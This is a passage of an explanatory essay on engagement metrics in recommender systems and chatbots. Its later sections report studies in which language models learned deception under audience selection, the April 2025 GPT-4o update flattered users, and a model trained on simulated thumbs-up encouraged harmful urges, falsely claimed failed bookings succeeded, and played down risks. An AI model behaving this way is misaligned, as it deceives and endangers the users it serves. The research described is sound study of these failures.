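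Readers might misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels gave similar results. A bigger problem is that Twitter's algorithm didn't rank tweets purely by engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting him, which Musk denied. We can't tell from comparing the two feeds how much of the difference came from predicting engagement and how much came from other rules. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general.

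The audit describes an earlier version of X, whose algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, fewer than it does now. The company, its users and its rules have also changed. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms. Users tended to engage more with lower-quality news, but the political slant that attracted engagement varied with each platform's dominant politics. An engagement target may therefore favour different material for different audiences, even if some of its effects are shared.

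### What ranking by stated preference changed

If engagement brings out people's impulses, a feed based on what they say they want might be calmer. Milli and colleagues tested this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had already judged. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

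The new selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

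People may sincerely prefer a feed in which only their opponents get insulted. In Facebook research that Milli and colleagues discuss, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, whereas on Twitter it increased exposure to their own political group. One explanation is that political loyalty is partly a considered preference, which more reflection would not remove.

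The researchers then broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side, but it added a value judgement that the users' answers didn't contain.

Nobody used these feeds in practice. The researchers could rearrange only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Someone who would have welcomed a polite argument from the other side may not have had one to choose. It is also unknown whether people would keep wanting the same things after months with such a feed.

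### How writers learn to supply it

Upworthy, a news site known for its headlines, used to test several headlines for a story by showing them to different readers at random and seeing which got the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of stories. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

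This is strong evidence about clicks, because random assignment rules out negative headlines having gone to more interested readers. But the effect is small. Upworthy's headlines got 5.7 million clicks from over 370 million displays, or about 154 clicks per 10,000 displays, and one more negative word would raise that to about 158. Clicks also don't measure whether readers were glad to have read the story. The experiments are old too, dating from 2012–2015 according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

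A site that keeps whichever headline gets the most clicks will drift toward negative headlines, even if its editors have no theory about negativity. At Upworthy, however, positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones. Its editors either had not learned that negative headlines got more clicks or had other reasons for writing as they did.

Ordinary users get feedback too, through likes and shares. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression In Online Social Networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people in total. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that they used machine-learning software to detect outrage and concentrated on controversies such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. When a user's outraged tweets drew more likes and retweets, that user tended to express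 more outrage afterwards. The same happened in the experiments, which used simulated versions of Twitter.

The experiments matter because the Twitter data alone have another explanation. During a growing scandal, people may get angrier and their angry tweets may also get more likes, without the likes causing the anger. But the experiments were small and didn't involve participants' real friends and followers.

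People also adjusted to the level of outrage that was normal in their network. According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, likes had a particularly strong effect on people in politically moderate networks. People in more extreme networks, where outrage was already common, were less sensitive to likes.

A ranking algorithm can strengthen this kind of learning. If it shows angry posts to more people, those posts will probably collect more likes, and their authors will learn faster. More angry posts would then appear in every feed, including chronological ones. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison would miss this effect, and so may understate what the algorithm does over time.

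It is less clear whether the authors' preferences have changed. A woman who gets 200 likes for denouncing a politician and three for praising a library may write more denunciations because she likes to be read. She has learned what her audience rewards, and may be no angrier than before. An experimenter could test this by removing the likes and seeing whether she kept writing denunciations.

### Do people come to need stronger material?

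A small invented model illustrates the idea that people build up a tolerance to intense content. Suppose a viewer's interest in a video equals its intensity minus the intensity she expects, and that each video moves her expectation halfway toward its own intensity. She starts by expecting 2. A video with an intensity of 4 gives her 2 units of interest and raises her expectation to 3. If the service keeps showing videos at 4, her interest falls to 1 and then to 0.5. To keep it at 2, the service has to show videos at 5, then 6, then 7.

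The escalation follows from two assumptions that may be false: that her expectation doesn't recover between visits, and that she has a single expectation for everything she watches. If she has a separate one for each subject, the service can show her chess, then gardening, then football, and return to chess once it feels fresh again. Habituation would then make her want variety but not greater intensity.

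The studies above offer little direct evidence of escalation. The experiment that paid people to use their phones less found that past use increases later demand, but it measured only minutes, so it can't show whether people moved to more intense videos or watched more of the same mild ones. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because, in formal models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person gets from later consumption, and their model leaves that out.

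Critics of YouTube have said that its recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" toward ever more extreme political videos. But later studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which suggests that many of them already wanted such material.

The Twitter audit is evidence against a strong version of the claim. Its participants used the site at least a few times a week, so they had plenty of time to get used to it, yet the algorithm's selections still made them angrier than the chronological feed did. If they had fully adapted to angry posts, there should have been no difference. They may have adapted partly, but the audit didn't compare them with newcomers, so we can't tell.

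A more recent experiment reduced the intensity of people's feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. If they had come to need toxic posts, we would expect the milder feed to bore them, at least at first. But a post can be intense without being toxic, for example by being funny or frightening.

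Tolerance might explain the lower sensitivity to likes in politically extreme networks, but Brady and colleagues' finding about norms offers another explanation. People surrounded by outrage may copy what everyone else does and have less need of likes to guide them. The study also examined what people post, which may not match what they enjoy reading. Popular accounts often explain escalation through the brain's reward system, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, describes the link between the outrage findings and reward processing as hypothetical.

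A good experiment would randomly assign people to a mild or an intense feed for several months, then let both groups choose from the same selection. If the intense-feed group chose stronger material than the other group and enjoyed mild material less, that would be evidence of escalation. If they chose milder material, they had probably tired of intensity. The experimenters should repeat the test after a few weeks away from the feed, because a tolerance that fades in that time matters less than one that lasts. They should also include unfamiliar subjects at every level of intensity, to distinguish a need for stronger material from a wish for something different.

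### Does engagement track value after all?

A defender of engagement could still reply that people generally spend time on things they like. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. The Twitter audit also offers some support, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. But a company that looked only at that average would have missed that users liked the algorithm's political selections less.

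Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies can check which situation they are in by surveying people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. Reminders to take a break provide another clue. Someone who still wants to watch will dismiss the reminder, but if many users leave as soon as it appears, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

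Defenders also reply that long-run retention corrects for bad content, because people eventually abandon a service that wastes their time. That correction works well for clickbait that destroys readers' trust, but less well for content that people regret yet keep returning to.

The two-system model can show the difference. Suppose again that v = 2 and q = 0.8, but users differ in what else they could do with their time, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. People with better alternatives quit first. A company that tracked only its remaining visitors' session length would make its content more moreish until visits lasted nearly 20 items, by which point almost everyone would have left. A company that tracked total viewing, and so took account of the viewing it lost when people quit, would stop at 10 items, just before anyone left. That is better for users, but a visit would then be worth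 2.5 on average, compared with 6.25 if the content weren't moreish and visits lasted five items. A company that accounts for retention has a reason not to drive people away, but no reason to make their visits worth more than is needed to keep them.

Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's algorithmic feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that Twitter tests its algorithms partly for whether users come back, and that pleasant feelings would bring them back. Readers were happier, but they were also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Of the researchers' five main preregistered hypotheses, only this one failed.

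Users can also try to correct the feed by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what this requires. In its version of the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay with it. In one example, someone wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer who distracts her. Suppose, to add numbers to the example, that she listens to the singer for 20 minutes whenever she starts and to calm music for 5. The singer then brings the service more listening time than calm music does, unless she refuses him more than three-quarters of the time.

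Each time she refuses, she gives up something she would have enjoyed, and she benefits only later, when the service has learned to play calm music. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. She may have to look far ahead, particularly because other listeners who do want the singer affect the service's predictions about her. A signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. But Milli and colleagues note that companies rarely get such signals from users on real platforms, so they still rank mainly by engagement.

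## Revenue and growth as targets

Users seldom tell a service what they don't want, so companies use what they can count to decide how to build the product. Teams at a large service are always proposing changes, such as bigger thumbnails, a shorter pause before the next video, or a new weight in the ranking formula. The company A/B tests each change, perhaps for a week or two. If retention or revenue goes up and nothing else the company monitors gets worse, it releases the change to everyone.

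The test can show that a change made people watch more, but not whether it did so by serving their tastes better or by altering them. The team that proposed the change has little reason to find out, since it already has the result it wanted and another proposal to test.

### How testing can select for influence

An invented model shows how influence could build up this way. Suppose each proposed change affects viewing in two ways. It serves people's existing tastes better or worse, by an amount s, and it shifts their tastes toward watching more or less, by an amount c. The test measures both together, with some error e:

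measured effect = s + c + e

Nobody is trying to change anyone's tastes, so c is as likely to be negative as positive. In this example, all three amounts vary independently around zero in a bell curve, with variances of 9 for s, 1 for c and 6 for e. The company keeps every change with a measured effect above zero. These changes have an average measured effect of about 3.2, which divides in proportion to the variances: 1.8 from better service, 0.2 from changed tastes and 1.2 from luck.

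After the company has kept 100 changes, people watch 180 units more because the service is better and 20 more because their tastes have changed. If the company had picked 100 proposals at random, their effects on tastes would have averaged zero.

The size of the effect depends on how differently the proposals change people's tastes. If c had a tenth of the spread, only about a thousandth of the real gain would come from changed tastes. A taste that takes six months to form also can't affect the result of a two-week test, so short tests would select only for better service. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, long tests could reveal an incentive that stays hidden from the ranking model.

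A company could roughly estimate c from a comparison like the one zdgroff proposed, by giving both groups the same version after the test and checking whether one group still watched more.

Companies test for clicks and time spent partly because these are easy to measure and improve. In an essay on aligning recommenders with users' values, Vendrov and Nixon argue that such measures are only weakly related to what users care about. They suggest that companies haven't built something better because the research is difficult and others would share the benefits without paying for it. They originally blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalisation, but later added that the evidence for specific harms was weak and speculative.

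### YouTube and watch time

YouTube had good reasons to switch from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time in March 2012. Under the click ranking, an uploader could succeed with a misleading thumbnail. The engineer Cristos Goodrow told Business Insider that whether people kept watching a video seemed a better estimate of the value they were getting. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier.

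YouTube said that the new ranking would also favour videos that increased viewing over successive videos as well as the next one. It took more watching as a sign that people were happier, and noted that this also created opportunities for revenue. When YouTube extended the change to search that October, it called the experimental results positive because people clicked less and watched more. But an experiment judged by watch time can't test whether watch time is a good measure of happiness.

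The company then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Viewers had been watching 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal was seven or eight times higher. YouTube reached it in October 2016, according to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation in the Daily Herald that drew on conversations with more than twenty current and recent employees.

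The investigation also reports that at a conference in 2017, someone asked the engineer Paul Covington how his team decided what the company's algorithm should aim for. "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," he replied, and the engineers then increased it. This division of work means the engineers can raise a metric without asking whether it is a good one, and the people who pick it don't have to know how the algorithm raises it.

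Some employees noticed problems anyway. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, and the company turned him down. In early 2018 an employee treated videos from the "alt-right", a far-right movement, as if they were a category of their own, and found that they attracted about as much engagement as music, sports or gaming. YouTube has said that extreme content generally doesn't perform well. Both could be true, because a category with many videos can attract a lot of engagement in total even if the average video does poorly.

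A YouTube spokeswoman told Bloomberg that since 2017 the company had used a measure called "responsibility", which included satisfaction survey results. In January 2019, YouTube adopted a version of Zunger's proposal. It would not tell Fortune (2019) whether it had stopped using watch time, and Search Engine Journal reported that in 2025 watch time still counted alongside surveys and other signals.

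In its later account of its recommendations, YouTube reports that limiting "borderline" videos led Americans to spend 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. It also reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, a longer test sometimes favours milder content. However, YouTube doesn't rely only on these measures, and says it would not want to recommend flat-earth videos even to people who report being very satisfied with them.

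The case shows a company adopting a proxy, judging changes by it, and taking years to act on some of its employees' objections. It doesn't show that optimising for watch time changed what viewers wanted. Viewing could have grown because more people had smartphones, or because the recommendations improved.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of its product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as the Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news* reports. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed.

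Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people would eventually leave.

Facebook measured success with points. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. The company then multiplied the points according to how the people involved knew each other. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 200 likes and two long comments would score 260, while a post with 10 likes and 40 long comments from people arguing would score 1,210.

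The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative posts.

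Facebook's surveys found that in the summer of 2018 many users felt their feeds had got worse. The new ranking apparently changed what people saw and how they responded without making them like the result, at least in the first few months. If it had quickly led them to want what it showed them, we would expect fewer complaints.

The company's data scientists proposed several remedies. One was to remove a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would share or comment on as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to her memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful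 social interactions. Under this rule, the company would reject a change that materially lowered the metric, even if the change reduced a problem that the metric had helped to cause.

The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook dropped a proposal to reduce the weight of the emojis in 2019, then cut it to one and a half likes in 2020. The company later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the suggestion that Facebook had singled out anger, since the company had given all five new emojis, including love, the same weight and had not intended the problems that followed.

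Penalties for harmful posts did not always help. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could still appear at the top of the feed after Facebook halved their scores.

Facebook's spokesman replied to the *Journal* that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. A spokesperson also told Fox Business that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

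### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Companies often defend their products by pointing out that people want them, a defence economists were debating long before social media. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith described a "dependence effect", by which production creates the wants that it then satisfies. Producers create wants actively, through advertising, and passively, because people come to want what their neighbours have. Galbraith argued that satisfying these wants can't justify production, since people would not have them without it. He made an exception for needs such as hunger, which people feel without advertising.

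Suppose a woman has ten wants and can satisfy them all. A company gives her five more and satisfies four of them. She now has fourteen satisfied wants instead of ten, but she also has an unsatisfied one, which she didn't have before. Galbraith argues that the higher count doesn't show that she is better off.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's argument was a non sequitur. Few wants are innate apart from those for food, shelter and sex. People learn to want novels and music because other people make them, and nobody concludes that literature is unimportant. Hayek also objected that Galbraith had confused influencing people's wants with determining them. Each producer tries to make people want its product, but rival producers, parents, teachers and friends also influence what people want, so no single producer determines it.

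Hayek's first objection applies to recommenders just as it did to advertising. A love of chess is no less valuable because a video service inspired it. The objection doesn't show that every acquired want is worth having, but Hayek's argument didn't depend on that claim.

Hayek's second objection is weaker when one service selects much of what a person sees and adjusts the selection to her responses. A soap manufacturer in 1961 had a few minutes of a customer's attention and couldn't see how she reacted. Still, an app's user can close it, and other companies are competing to show her something else. Hayek argued that such competition kept any one producer from controlling her wants, but it could also push every producer toward the methods that attract her attention most reliably.

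### Language models competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competition affects language models. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

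During training, a model wrote two versions of each message. The language model GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who commented on both versions and each chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

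These are the results for text feedback:

| Job and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

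In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

The paper reports most of these changes as percentage increases, which makes them look larger. Qwen's 40% rise in misleading sales pitches is from about nine pitches in 1,024 to thirteen. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time in a forced choice between two pitches.

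Some results depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, by averages of 19% and 18% respectively. False claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the simulated result. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but the comparison did not test whether people would notice the false claims. Customers who received a case made of a different material from the one advertised might return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise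 fabrications. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would also have been a useful control, because some of the deception might have come from the extra training itself rather than the audience's choices.

The experiment supports the claim that selecting for success can favour methods that nobody requested. It doesn't show any change in what people want, because the audience's tastes stayed the same while the models learned to exploit them. Testing whether competition also changes an audience would take a different experiment, with people who remember earlier messages.

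### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earns money from subscriptions, services for businesses, fees from developers who use its models and, since 2026, advertising. It began testing advertisements in the United States in February. Advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks of launch and $1 billion by August, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by late October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. They appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

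OpenAI says it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that the company also has controls to keep ads out of conversations in which someone seems emotionally vulnerable. OpenAI told Insider.gr that advertisers can't read users' private conversations. Insider.gr's article, *OpenAI*, also reports that rival Anthropic mocked the move to advertising in a Super Bowl commercial.

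These assurances come from the company that sells the advertisements. Outsiders could check part of the claim by asking the same questions on accounts with and without advertisements, and comparing how often the answers favour advertisers. The boundary may become harder to define because OpenAI has begun testing chat agents sponsored by businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to let businesses interact with consumers in "more native ways".

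Even if advertisers never influence a chatbot's answers, advertising may affect which version the company releases. A subscriber on a fixed plan pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and each message uses computing power that the company pays for. The company wants her to renew, but has no direct reason to want longer conversations. On a free plan with advertisements, the company can show more of them in a longer conversation. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT by advertising revenue, the more talkative or ingratiating one might win even if it never recommended a product. Such a version can also win on users' approval alone, as an update to GPT-4o did in 2025 before OpenAI withdrew it for flattery.

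Comparing free and paid accounts would miss this effect if both used the same model. A better test would be to compare the versions the company considered releasing and find out how much weight it gave to conversation length and return visits when choosing between them, but only the company has those records.

### When an unplanned effect becomes deliberate

Henry Ashton's definition of intent, introduced earlier for AI systems, also works for companies. Among other things, it requires foresight. A company that keeps a new version of its product because retention rose, without knowing that the version changed people's tastes, doesn't meet the definition. It may meet it if it keeps the version after its researchers have explained the effect and offered an alternative.

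By that standard, Facebook had come close to intending an angrier feed by April 2020. Its researchers had reported the problem, a remedy was available, and Zuckerberg was reluctant to give up the interactions the existing system produced. But foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. Carmakers know that some customers will die in crashes, and we don't say they intend the deaths. We can tell the two apart by asking what the company would do if it could remove the effect without giving anything up. The condition Zuckerberg set suggests he would have accepted a calmer feed if it hadn't reduced interactions. He was tolerating the anger, which may still be a serious fault.

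The memos also concern angry posts and the people who write them, and don't show that Facebook knew it was changing what its users wanted to read. A company may therefore knowingly keep a harmful metric without knowing that it has this effect. Sometimes a company has reasons to stay ignorant. According to Bloomberg's investigation, YouTube's lawyers advised employees who didn't work on moderation to avoid searching for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken the company's legal position.

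In a trial that ended on 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent. It also found that they knew their platforms could harm minors but failed to warn users adequately. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that addictive use had contributed to her depression and other problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

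The case concerned the design of the apps rather than the posts on them, because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* lists infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations among the features the jury considered defective. It also describes the verdict as a finding that the companies deliberately addicted children, but the jury didn't have to find that, because negligence doesn't require intent. For the punitive damages, jurors found "malice, oppression or fraud", and in California malice can mean either a wish to injure people or a conscious disregard for their safety. A company that understands a danger and leaves its product unchanged could fit the second meaning.

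Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is complex and can't be linked to a single app. Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, testified that problematic use is real but different from clinical addiction. Google said that YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site. The jurors split 10–2. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The trial was the first test case among more than 2,000 similar lawsuits in California. The jury decided what happened to one young woman, based on the evidence it heard, so the verdict can't show how often the same features have the same effect on others.

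A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case. According to IBTimes UK, the jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services.

European regulators can act against addictive design without proving that a company meant to addict anyone. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to users' well-being. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, both covering addictive design. TikTok later agreed to withdraw a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations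 broke the law, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called this description of its platform false and said it would contest the finding. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

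## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A recommender can only choose among posts and videos that other people have made, while a chatbot composes a new answer for each person, who may be undecided about what to think or do. If developers train the chatbot on users' approval, the ratings affect the advice itself and not just which advice appears first.

Training a chatbot on its users' approval can encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Approval is a reasonable thing to train on because people usually approve of correct and useful answers, but they also like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as tailoring its answers to the quirks of the people who judge them, which makes the answers look better without improving them.

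### Where the approval comes from

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have no personal stake in the answers, and the chatbot has no information about who will judge it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on these ratings can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that raters share on average. When users rate the answers they receive, they care how those answers make them feel, and the chatbot can use the conversation, and sometimes stored notes from earlier ones, as clues to what each user likes.

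Users' ratings are also free, so a company can keep collecting them for as long as people use the product. They are less convenient than comparisons between two answers, because a user who presses thumbs-up rates only one. Developers therefore need a training method that can learn from separate good and bad examples.

Retention, meaning whether people keep talking and come back, is a third source. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chai, a company that runs companion chatbots, described training them for engagement. A company can also select for retention through A/B tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company tests a new model on a small number of users, it looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use.

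*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, describes research in which conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. People with delusions may write more whatever the chatbot says. But if the endorsement keeps them talking, a company that selects for long conversations will also favour chatbots that endorse delusions.

### A rating that comes after the answer

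Nobody can rate an answer before reading it, and by then it may have changed her mind. Let r(a, θ) be the mark that a person in state of mind θ would give to answer a. The rating that the company collects has two parts:

rating = r(a, before) + [r(a, after) − r(a, before)]

A user's rating of an answer can be split into two parts. The first is the rating she would have given in her original state of mind. The second is how much the answer raised or lowered her rating by changing her. Training pushes up the total.

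Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and suspects that she was in the wrong. A chatbot could suggest that she apologise, or it could argue that her sister was to blame. If neither answer changed her mind or mood, she would give the first 7 out of 10 and the second 5, because the second sounds like flattery. But reading the first embarrasses her a little, so she gives it 6. Reading the second convinces her that she was right, so she finds it perceptive and gives it 9. The company records the 6 and the 9, so training favours the second answer.

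Even if developers could measure how much approval a chatbot gained by changing users' minds, subtracting it wouldn't solve the problem, because good explanations also earn approval that way. Someone who misunderstands compound interest may think a correct answer is wrong until she follows the reasoning. Developers can't tell from her rating alone whether the chatbot taught her or misled her.

A single answer can both change the rater's mind and earn the reward, so even a myopic system, which optimises only for immediate reward, has an incentive to change her mind. If she rates a longer conversation at the end, she judges all of it from her final state of mind. This is an example of what researchers call a final-reward objective.

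### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more specific account three days later, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

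An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If a first change makes users' ratings 15% of the reward, the frank answer stays ahead, 7.55 to 7.3. If a second change has the same effect as raising that share to 25%, the flattering answer moves ahead, 7.5 to 7.25.

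OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its automatic tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it released the model because users had responded well.

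After two days of monitoring, the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that this was a mistake. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The episode is good evidence that a company's ordinary process can select for flattery without anyone asking for it, but weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from training the same model without that signal. The accounts also don't show that the update changed what anyone wanted, since people may have enjoyed flattery just as much before it.

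The two accounts also propose different remedies. In the first, OpenAI promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery that they enjoy for years. In the second, OpenAI commits to blocking a release because of bad behaviour even when the user tests look good. Zuckerberg had set the opposite condition for Facebook's feed in 2020, when he ruled out changes that reduced interactions too much.

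### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues tested what stronger training on users' feedback might produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to produce more answers like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Other copies of Llama played the users and gave the ratings, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

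There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful urge the user already had | To encourage the urge |
| Help with bookings | News that the booking had gone through | To claim success after the booking system failed, or to cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on a risky act | The user's good mood if she went ahead | To play down the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
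| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

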